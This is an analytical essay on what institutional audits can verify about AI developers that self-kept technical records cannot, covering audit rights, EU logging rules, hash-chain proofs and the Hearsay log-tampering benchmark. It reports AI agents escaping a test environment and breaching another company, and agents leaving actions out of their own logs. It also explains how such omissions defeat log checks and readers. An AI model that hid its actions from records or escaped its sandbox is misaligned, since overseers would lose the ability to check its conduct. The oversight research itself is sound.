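# Institutional oversight of AI and computing power: what it can verify that technical records cannot

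## The claim, its terms and its premises

Institutional oversight of AI is the checking of AI developers, and of others who operate large numbers of AI chips, by bodies that can see more than the operators choose to publish. These bodies include private auditors, government regulators, and review boards inside and outside the companies. They work alongside a growing amount of data from the computer systems, including logs of what a model did, test scores, accounts of chip use, and power readings. Some recent laws are based on the assumption that these data leave important questions unanswered and that institutions can answer some of them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that under California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies have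 the power to verify what the companies say. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

An oversight body might have to determine whether OpenAI carried out every safety assessment it had promised before it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes tiers for grading models and commits the company to a suite of evaluations before deployment. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported that, according to the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, OpenAI had published no such tiers with any of its three major releases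 since the framework. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance.

If OpenAI gave an examiner the full log of its evaluation system, the examiner could see which tests ran, on which version of the model, on what date and with what score. If a promised test first appeared a week after the release, that would be strong evidence of a broken promise. A log showing every promised test on time would be less conclusive, because it could not rule out another run, with a worse score, that nobody recorded. OpenAI writes that its finding on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The log would also not show who made that judgment, what they had read, or whether anyone overruled them.

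A log also cannot establish what a company promised. OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so people can argue about whether a missing tier breaks a commitment at all. An earlier dispute was about similar wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the same law with another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the watchdog had misread a passage that OpenAI itself called "ambiguous", and that the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. More logging would not have helped much, because somebody had to decide what the passage meant.

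### Terms

A *technical record* is data that a computer system produces, or that someone produces about it. Examples include the evaluation log above for an AI model and a ledger of the chip-hours each project used for computing power. The *audited party* is the company, team or state whose conduct is in question, and it usually writes these records itself. An *independent record* covers the same events but comes from someone the audited party does not control. For example, an electricity supplier's meter records a data centre's power use separately from the data centre's own meter. A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since it was written. This is different from *completeness*, which means that the record contains every relevant event.

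*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set beforehand. An *audit right* entitles an outside examiner, by contract, pledge or law, to see non-public information. Anthropic granted one in October 2026 to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes. The example for computing power is still a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to see how a company allocates its compute, along with model internals, governance records and staff interviews.

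Unlike an audit right, *regulator access* is held by a public authority under law and backed by penalties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, provides an example. When the EU's AI Office inspects an operator whose AI systems it supervises, its officials may enter the operator's premises, copy books and data, ask staff for explanations, and order the operator to give access to the AI system. The power of entry covers any of the operator's business premises in the EU, so it would presumably cover a data centre that the operator owns there, but it would not cover one in Texas.

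Finally, in *institutional review*, a standing body inside or outside the company examines decisions and safety arguments. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal example, and its recommendations inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk. A similar body for computing power would be a committee that must approve any very large training run before engineers get the chips for it.

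### Three premises

With these terms, the claim that institutions form a separate layer of oversight comes apart into three premises:

1. Records that the audited party controls cannot establish some of the facts that oversight needs.
2. Institutions with access rights can establish some of those facts.
3. These institutions are competent and independent enough for their findings to deserve more trust than the records.

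The premises can fail separately. If only the first is true, there are some facts about AI development that nobody can establish. If the first two are true but the third is not, an institution could in principle establish those facts, but nobody would have much reason to believe its reports.

The case for the first premise begins with the ordinary observation that whoever both acts and keeps the record of the action can leave things out. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a proof about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails. They give a claim the verdict *undecidable* when the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. An *auditable claim*, as they define it, must come with a policy, a scope, a list of obtainable records and who writes them, and a decision rule, all fixed before the check.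 "Our agent is safe" does not qualify because it specifies none of these.

The second premise depends largely on what the institution does with its access. It can obtain a record that someone else wrote, question the people who were present, or inspect things directly. An institution that only receives the audited party's documents is not much better placed than the public, and legal authority alone does not change this. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the review of AI systems in US government agencies, states that courts can verify that an agency produced its documentation and followed the specified procedures, but not that the documentation is accurate.

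The argument depends most on the third premise, which currently has the least support. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation that followed. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Even if the researchers are excellent, their findings share some of the weakness of the audited party's own records when that party shapes the questions, the access and the final text.

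That arrangement was not unusual. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that developers generally decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. There is also a trade-off between access and independence that more money would not remove. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of evaluators embedded in the companies, who see a lot, with a larger group of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. Competence in this field depends partly on access, so the two halves of the third premise can conflict.

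METR's arrangement with Anthropic is better on paper, since METR may publish without approval and may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic still decides what falls into the redaction categories, as Neely points out. Brundage and colleagues propose going further, with mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They would also have each audit state its assurance level, meaning how much confidence its access and methods can justify. These measures are mostly plans. But the third premise requires a comparison with the records, and an auditor with moderate skill and some independence might still be worth more than a log the company could edit at will.

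### Three gaps in the records

"The logs are not enough" can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

Some events never enter the record, whether or not anyone is concealing them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, relay a case with no concealment. A provider of verification tools observed pages at 3,413 public addresses and computed a digest of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its instrument might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's limit. A digest of such a reading is correct and a signature on it would verify, but the digest is evidence only about the first part of the page. The usual remedy for missing events is a second record, written by someone else, that an examiner can compare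 with the first.

Some other facts, about people and organisations, do not appear in logs. An approval under a manager's account shows that someone used the account. It does not show whether the manager understood the request, meant to approve it, or had the authority to do so, and a more detailed log of the same click would not show this either. An examiner has to look at who had delegated what to whom, and ask the people involved. Even then the result is testimony, which can be false or sincerely mistaken. Institutions can therefore provide evidence of understanding and intent that a log lacks, but they do not establish either in the way a meter establishes a reading.

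Technical records also omit systems and chips outside the boundary they cover. OpenAI's framework applies to models above certain legal thresholds of training compute, and to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases" internally. Even a flawless log of every evaluation under the framework would contain nothing about a model that falls outside it. The hardware equivalent is *undeclared compute*, the use of AI chips that the operator has not reported to the body checking it. The power readings from a declared data centre may be perfect, but the training run in question may have happened in another building. A second record of the declared site would not reveal that run, so someone has to search more widely, through chip sales, site visits or people who know about it.

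### A law that relies on records: Article 12 of the EU AI Act

All three gaps affect the EU AI Act's logging duty. The duty applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement (Annex III of the Act) and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that these systems be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist. The logging must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and letting the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

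The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. The log must give the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A log that meets these requirements names the two people who confirmed a match, but does not show whether they studied the faces or just clicked through. The Act covers human oversight in separate duties, which keeping a log does not fulfil. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority.

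Article 12 also does not require that logs resist tampering or that an independent writer keep a second record. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues object to the view that Article 12 logging is sufficient. The article requires recording but does not specify which records, from which writers, would settle a given claim. A general law could hardly list these for every use of AI, however, and technical standards on logging are in preparation. Delay in preparing standards is one reason the European Union gives for postponing the high-risk rules.

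Under the 2026 amendment, the logging duty in Article 12 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, so as of December 2026 it binds nobody yet. The new dates also cover the other requirements in the same group, including human oversight. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so the duty may never apply to some of them. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

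### The rival view: proofs instead of institutions

One could accept everything so far about ordinary logs and still reject the claim, arguing that cryptographic and hardware proofs could make records strong enough that nobody needs to trust an auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it can withstand. Grade 0 is an AI agent's own account of what it did. Grade 1 covers logs that the agent cannot alter but its provider can. Grade 2 covers records whose fingerprint is held by an outside witness, so that later changes can be detected. Grade 3 covers records from *attested execution*, in which protected hardware provides proof of what code ran, so that even the operator cannot fabricate an entry in the first place. *Verifiable inference*, a less mature technique for proving that a particular output came from a particular computation, would also belong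 in grade 3.

Attested records are a serious alternative to human inspectors. For checking whether a given test ran on a given model and produced a given score, an attested record could be better than three researchers with six days and a list of seven questions. It could also avoid exposing trade secrets to a visitor, and a signature, unlike an inspector, can't be influenced by flattery or low pay.

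The attestation proof assumes that the protected hardware and the outside witness are sound, so people must still trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever runs the witness. It covers only what passes through the attested machine and does not record activity on chips that do not take part. An attested record of a partial observation is still partial, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to carry a separate declaration of what it covers. A proof that a test ran does not show whether it was the right test or how the people in charge interpreted the score.

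Under their scheme for grading audits, a high grade requires both institutional oversight and good technical records. The scheme scores an audit on the auditor's independence, on how few components any AI tools used in the audit share with the system being audited, and on the strength of the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. A company that reviews itself with unforgeable evidence gets 0. An outside auditor with enforceable access rights who reads only logs that the provider could have altered gets at most 1.

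## What a record written by the audited party can prove

### Hash chains and signatures

Most designs for trustworthy AI logs use a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, and in practice nobody can find a second piece of data that gives the same string. The logging program stores each entry together with a hash that it computes from the entry and from the previous hash. If eᵢ is the content of entry number i and H is the hash function, the stored hash is

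hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

If somebody changes entry 40 in a log of 100 entries, the stored hash h₄₀ no longer matches the entry. If they replace h₄₀ as well, h₄₁ stops matching, and so on to the end. Hiding the change therefore means recomputing all 61 hashes from h₄₀ to h₁₀₀, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Because the recomputed chain will end in a different value, the chain protects the log only if somebody else already holds a copy of the original h₁₀₀, called a *checkpoint*. A digital signature adds evidence of origin, since only the holder of a secret key can produce it. But if the audited party holds the key, it can sign the rewritten chain too.

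*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the integrity of agent logs on four levels: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. Only two of the agent-logging approaches it surveyed offered any protection against tampering.

Even the best cryptographic logs depend on conditions that their designers stated early on. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey described a method for keeping logs on a machine that an attacker might take over. It stops the attacker from secretly altering or destroying entries written before the takeover, but it doesn't protect what the machine writes afterwards. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) requires the party that keeps the log to be able to prove that individual events are still there and that the log is consistent with its earlier states. However, it assumes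 that the clients who submit events are trustworthy. In an audit of an AI company, the client is usually the company's own agent or evaluation system, which is what the auditor wants to check.

### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors have long had to work from books that the audited company writes itself. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, distinguishes *occurrence*, meaning that recorded transactions took place, from the completeness of the accounts.

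Auditors test whether recorded sales occurred and whether the record is complete by working in opposite directions, as ACCA, an international body of accountants, explains to its students. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries in the sales ledger and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To test completeness, the auditor starts from customer orders and traces them forward into the ledger. An auditor who starts from the ledger can check every entry and never find a sale that was left out. In a 2021 review of audit files, ACCA reported that some auditors had made this mistake by checking recorded debts to suppliers against invoices when they should have looked for unrecorded debts.

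A valid hash chain shows that the entries are the ones somebody committed to earlier, but entries can still be false or missing. Designers of agent logs generally acknowledge this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing the hashes of agent records on a blockchain, but concedes that this does not by itself prove that the event was captured authentically. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, lists completeness as a non-goal.

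Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, showed that a hash chain can lose entries without any dishonesty and still verify. The system tested, Oathpost, decides whether to allow each action an AI agent requests, and writes the decision to a hash chain before it answers. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected its components in 13 ways while client programs kept their own list of the answers they received. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every answer on the clients' list had a record in the chain. Shaw then weakened the setup so that the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk, and crashed the database in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the record, at least one in each run. Every chain still verified because the lost entries were the newest, so losing them only shortened the chain. Shaw found the loss by comparing the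 chain with the clients' list, which is the auditor's forward test.

An "allowed" entry in this log also does not show that the action ran. In the original setup, 287 requests had a recorded decision but never received an answer, and 4,548 answers came so late that the client software would have given up waiting. Shaw also assumed that the operator was honest and that every action went through Oathpost. A dishonest operator could delete the newest entries before a checkpoint covered them, and at times several hundred entries had no checkpoint yet. According to a draft internet standard that Shaw quotes, "no check of records can answer" whether any actions never reached the log.

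### Making a claim checkable

Zhao and colleagues start from the same distinction and ask what an auditor may conclude when records are missing. Their paper builds on *Auditable Agents*, which judges whether each action complies with a policy or violates it, unless the record lacks a field that the policy depends on. Nian and colleagues prove that if no relevant step has this field, the policy is undecidable however many other events the log contains. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) had already classified statements about a log as true, false or unknown, because real logs are incomplete.

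Zhao and colleagues move from single actions to claims about many. Their example is a firm whose AI agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this as it stands, because it names no period, no records and no meaning of "approves". Zhao and colleagues therefore rewrite it with the four elements of an auditable claim:

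- Policy and version: under version 3 of the firm's policy P-7, every email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.
- Actions and period: all emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026.
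- Obtainable records and their writers: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass.
- Decision rule: the conditions for each verdict, set out below.

The structure comes from professional assurance, where practitioners must check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting the work. Rewriting the claim has drawbacks, though. The new claim doesn't cover emails without attachments, so the firm could satisfy it while sending a thousand of those without anyone's approval. It also allows one grant to cover several documents for the same recipient. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that people who must confirm every action may start to approve actions without checking them. That is plausible, but a reader of the firm's original sentence would probably not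 expect a shared grant.

The decision rule has three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* when the required records show that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conforms to the policy. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

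### Why identical records force the same verdict

The proofs rest on the following assumptions. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. These records may omit actions, but they contain no invented ones. Independent writers, for example the mail gateway, keep an accurate record of everything that passes through them. The audited party cannot control these writers, and it cannot alter or forge what they write. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

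A *world* is one complete history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A *sound rule* uses only the records and returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if the claim is false.

The main lemma concerns two worlds, w₁ and w₂, in which the rule reads the same records, but the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. The rule must return the same verdict in both because its verdict depends only on the records. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

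Suppose that in world w₁ the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In world w₂ it also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log contains only a and b in both worlds, so no analysis of it can distinguish w₁ from w₂.

Three corollaries follow by constructing such pairs of worlds.

The corollary on *coverage* applies if a violating action could be added to any world without changing the independent records that the rule uses. A sound rule then never returns "supported". If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, there is a second world with one extra violating action, which the audited party leaves out of its log. The records are the same in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second, so the lemma applies. An auditor who reads only the audited party's own records is always in this position.

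The corollary on *authorization* covers policies that require a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the file. The independent records might not show such an approval for some action, for example because only the agent recorded it or because the independent log omits the recipient. In that case, there is a twin world with the same records in which nobody approved the action, so "supported" is again unavailable.

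The corollary on *integrity* covers signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders. An action that the audited party never recorded changes no signed entry or checkpoint, so the log passes verification whether or not the action happened. Under the same condition as the coverage corollary, these protections cannot justify "supported". An outside checkpoint prevents the company from rewriting its log later, but not from leaving something out at the start.

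One partial remedy is to have programs that the agent does not control number the events. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for recording what groups of AI agents do, in which separate witness programs number every event, such as a tool call or a message between agents, on the channels they cover. If event 42 is missing, an auditor can see the gap. *HANSARD* states as a remaining assumption that every channel has a witness. An action on a channel without one gets no number and leaves no gap, so the coverage corollary still applies to that channel.

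### Why contradiction is easier than support

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the records show one action in scope, and a grant log that is complete for the relevant period contains no grant for it, then the verdict "contradicted" is correct in every world with those records. The action happened in all of those worlds, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing. It had no valid grant in any of them, because the complete log would have contained it. The claim covered every email, so one exception is enough to contradict it.

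To support the same claim, an auditor has to account for every email the agent sent in March, including any it did not log. That requires independent records that would have shown a violating email if the agent had sent one.

An entry in the audited company's own log can help prove a violation, since under the model the company does not invent actions. But the log can never clear the company without an independent record. Lawyers treat admissions in a somewhat similar way. A company therefore gains little from keeping a more detailed log if nobody else keeps one, and every additional entry might reveal a violation.

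### The email claim in five evidence states

Zhao and colleagues follow the March claim through five situations, A to E, each with different evidence. They created the records as teaching examples and did not run an agent.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any domain and includes an approval step. The auditor learns what the agent could do, and that it has broader permissions than it needs for its task of writing to one outside lawyer. A configuration contains no emails, so the auditor cannot determine whether the March claim is true.

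State B adds three agreeing records for one email, tx-19. The agent's log lists grant g-5531. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that the user Alvarez approved this grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. At 10:02:15 the gateway recorded the delivery, with a matching hash it had computed itself. This email met the policy. Verifying the March claim would still require the same match for every other delivery.

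In State C, the agent sent an attachment to a press address on 6 March. Its log entry for this email, tx-23, includes a confirmation that Alvarez apparently clicked in the agent's chat window, but does not identify a grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The authorization server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none for this email, which contradicts the March claim.

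A person may well have approved tx-23 in the everyday sense. But the click does not count, because the agent's own interface recorded it and because P-7 requires a grant. As with any logged approval, the records do not show what Alvarez understood, and the verdict does not determine who is legally responsible.

State D concerns another email, tx-31. The agent's entry names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No surviving record shows a grant, but one may have existed, so the auditor cannot report a violation and the verdict is undecidable.

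In State E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account, and the authorization server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent that email by a route it does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have sent it, since people can use the same account. The gateway's record is independent of the agent, but it does not show who sent the email. Whether the agent committed a violation remains undecidable until another record identifies the sender, such as a gateway entry identifying the program that connected.

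Comparing tx-23 with tx-31 shows that the firm receives a worse verdict for the email whose grant log it kept than for the one whose log it lost. Zhao and colleagues would have auditors report the lost log as a separate failure, but they leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is incomplete. Never counting gaps against a firm would reward careless record-keeping, but always counting them would penalize honest firms for disk failures. The proofs do not settle this choice, so somebody with authority over the firm has to make it.

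### Records that lack the right content

A log can contain every event and still be useless for answering a legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a human was able to intervene, or whether an agent's delegated authority was valid when it was used. It does not cover general properties of a system, such as fairness or robustness.

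Janssen defines a question as answerable from a record when some procedure could recover the correct answer from the record alone. This is close to the lemma about identical records, by which no such procedure exists if the same record fits both a "yes" and a "no". The questions all have the form "Did an event of a certain legal category stand in a certain relation to another event?" According to Janssen, they are answerable only if the record contains both the *typing*, which assigns the events to their legal categories, and the *relation* in question, such as where information came from or whether a permission was still in force.

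One example is an information barrier inside an organisation, like those banks keep between their advisers and their traders. Agent A can read a "deal room" containing confidential information that could move share prices, and Agent B can send messages to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed, but the barrier fails if information that A read in the deal room ends up in a message from B.

An ordinary log might show that A opened a file at 10:00, that B messaged the desk at 10:20, and that both actions were permitted. An investigator may find the timing suspicious, but it does not show that information from the file reached the desk. To establish a breach, the record must also show that the message derived from the file (the relation) and that the file was on the confidential side and the desk on the other (the typing). The relation alone would show that information travelled from the file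 to the message, but not that the file was confidential.

A stricter definition of the barrier, which computer scientists call noninterference, requires roughly that B's messages would have been the same whatever A had read. Establishing this generally requires comparing several possible runs, so a log of one run is not enough. The practical alternative is to label confidential information and keep the label attached wherever the information goes. A single log can then show a breach, provided the labels survive. Janssen notes that they may be lost when a model summarises a document or when a person carries information from one screen to another, and that labelling also cannot track what happens inside the model. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, because summarising documents is a large part of their work.

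Janssen does not present the criterion as sufficient. A record can have the right typing and relations and still be false, selective or written in bad faith, so the criterion provides "legibility, not truthfulness". If the audited party also writes the labels, for example by deciding which files count as confidential, the auditor has to trust them as much as the rest of the log. The same problem affects the EU's logging duty in Article 12, which, as Janssen reads it, does not even require the typing or the relations.

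The criterion may seem close to a tautology, since a record can't answer a question if it lacks the information on which the answer depends. To test whether it is trivial, Janssen proposes an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would receive only an action log, another the log and a graph of where information came from, and the third a full record with both the relations and the legal categories. The experts could also reply that they cannot determine the answer. If the panel with only the log resolved the relational questions as well as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial in this setting. When Janssen published this version in July 2026, recruitment had not begun.

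### How far the proofs support the premise

The first premise, that self-kept records leave some necessary facts open, requires few assumptions if it is read as a claim about certainty. The lemma depends only on whether an unrecorded violation is possible, not on how dishonest companies are. Applying it to real audits is harder, for several reasons.

The positive half of the scheme depends on honest and accurate independent writers. In the email case, these writers are other teams in the same firm. The identity team exports the grant log, the IT department exports the delivery log, and nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint of the agent's log. That may be enough to establish whether the agent's team followed the rules. If a regulator wants to know whether the firm did, the firm is the audited party and all three logs are its own, so the coverage corollary applies to all of them together.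 OpenAI would be in the same position if it offered the records of its computing cluster to corroborate those of its evaluation system.

An outside record can become less reliable if it reaches the auditor through the audited company, which could have altered it. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from internal sources alone. But when a company hands over electronic information from an outside source, the auditor must find out how the company handled it, and either test whether the company modified it or test the controls that would prevent modification. An AI auditor who receives an electricity supplier's readings from the data centre's operator would have to do something similar, or ask the supplier directly.

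The assumption that the audited party never invents actions fits emails better than safety tests. A firm that wants to hide an unapproved email will leave it out of the log, but a developer that promised a test and did not run it is tempted to add an entry with a good score. Without the assumption, the lemma still holds and the negative results become broader, since an invented test and a real one can leave the same log. However, the proof that one exception contradicts a claim becomes weaker. In State C, the auditor relies partly on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent tx-23. If people can write false entries, somebody might have sent the email from the shared account and made it look like the agent's work.

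A sound rule must also never be wrong, which is a stricter requirement than financial auditors face. The PCAOB's standard requires them to have enough evidence for a reasonable basis for an opinion, and they routinely work from samples. Zhao and colleagues explicitly leave aside sampling and the question of which errors are large enough to matter. "Undecidable" therefore covers both a log that is almost certainly complete and one that is probably missing half its entries. A company's log can be decent evidence without being proof, especially if the company had no particular reason to expect anyone to examine the events in question.

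In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tries to quantify this uncertainty with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The first log contains 48 of the 60 actions in the second, or 80%. If the two logs lose entries independently, the first log's 80 actions are about 80% of all actions, so the true total is about 100. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

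Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while switching parts of the logging system off and on, then compared the estimates with a complete count withheld from the estimator. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 planned runs had integrity problems. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, too close to the 90% target set in advance to show that the method met it. The method needed a record of the final state of the environment, such as changed files and sent messages. With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

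In Theodoro's simulations, when losses were a fifth heavier among the actions that the final-state record could not show, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. This is worrying for an auditor because the interval was barely wider than before, so the output gave no sign of the error. Someone concealing violations causes this kind of selective loss on purpose, by omitting the actions that are hardest to see elsewhere. The method is therefore better suited to unreliable logs than to dishonest ones. An estimate that eight emails are missing also would not show whether any of them lacked a grant.

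The conditions in Zhao and colleagues' corollaries are necessary for support but not sufficient. Sufficiency also requires, for example, a gateway that no action can bypass. "Every external email passes the gateway" is a claim about the firm's network, and the gateway's log cannot establish it, because an email that went around the gateway would not be in that log. Somebody has to examine the network or find evidence of emails at the receiving end.

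Neither paper measures how much this matters in practice. Zhao and colleagues state that their email case measures nothing and that they did not test the method. They suggest planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields or whole logs, re-signing a shortened log, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that is right. The proofs show that a self-written log can hide a violation, but not how often an outside record would expose it, which researchers have begun to examine with benchmarks such as Hearsay.

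## Experiments on detecting false or incomplete records

The most detailed experiment so far concerns AI agents that repair software. Such an agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the program that runs commands and other tools for the model and returns the results. The harness usually also writes the only record of the run. In *Hearsay* (published in September 2026 and extended in November), Dai, Yang and colleagues asked whether someone who was not present could check that record. They tested a hash chain that the harness computes, human and AI readers, and an independent record, which they call a ledger.

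An earlier benchmark, Solozobov's *DEMM-Bench* (2026), tested five automatic checks that only detect whether an audit record of the right kind is present. On 64 constructed cases, these checks systematically overstated what the record could prove. Dai and colleagues instead used records that real harnesses had written.

### What agent programs record

Dai and colleagues first had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and quote a file and line for each verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three came closest, with logs to which the program only adds entries, and one of these also computed a checksum over its own log. The other thirteen had nothing similar. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the last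 partial credit. Human annotators rechecked some of the first model's verdicts on other properties of the code, but none on this one.

The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement the model had never made. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This was predictable, but a hash chain is the easiest kind of protection for a framework to add.

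Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call (a request to run a command or use another tool) per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an unsupported setting. In 28 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls, 37 of which were missing from the saved records. At least one call was missing in 19 of the runs.

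SWE-agent had refused most of these calls, so they presumably changed nothing. But an investigator may also want to know what an agent tried to do, and these records look complete. Across 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses in the main experiment, the researchers found 33 with gaps or errors that would mislead a reader. Nearly all came from SWE-agent, so the overall rate of 9% is a poor estimate of the rate for other programs.

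### The benchmark

The five harnesses were aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Each attempted fourteen programming tasks twice, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreate faults from real incidents in small, newly written programs. In one, a "dry run" option changes data it should leave untouched. The other six tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bugs in open-source software. Claude Sonnet 5 was the model used in the first 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in another 140, and GPT-5.5 in 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

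Sonnet, DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Pro then served as readers. For each run, they received the harness's record and two items the researchers had produced themselves: the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end. They had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, and say whether the agent had fixed it and whether anyone had altered the record. The study also includes work by 33 human volunteers, who each did one part of this reading or checked the scoring. They were acquaintances of the researchers, not professional auditors.

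The readers had to quote the passages they based each answer on. A fixed rule for each record format then found the passage and labelled its author as the agent, the harness, or somebody outside the harness. In one record, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message restated this as "All checks pass". A quotation from the tool's output counts as *corroborated*, while the agent's sentence counts as *narration*. The standard for corroboration is lenient, since the harness recorded the tool's output and could have changed it. A stricter label, *witnessed*, covers only material from outside the harness. Five volunteers labelled 100 quotations and agreed with the rule on 82.

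To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers used a script to copy 115 records and remove, change or add one entry in each copy. The first alterations were too easy to spot, because Sonnet picked the altered version 84% of the time when it saw both side by side. The researchers revised the script five times, until Sonnet was right only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek was still right 61% of the time, which is significantly better than guessing. The results below therefore apply to fairly careful alterations, and readers would probably catch clumsy ones more often.

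The researchers registered their design and predictions before the first run and before each later experiment. Of 59 predictions about the later experiments, 45 held as written, and the researchers list those that failed. They chose a few measures after seeing results, including the "witnessed" label and the rule that an answer counts as correct if at least two of three grading models accept it.

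### What readers noticed

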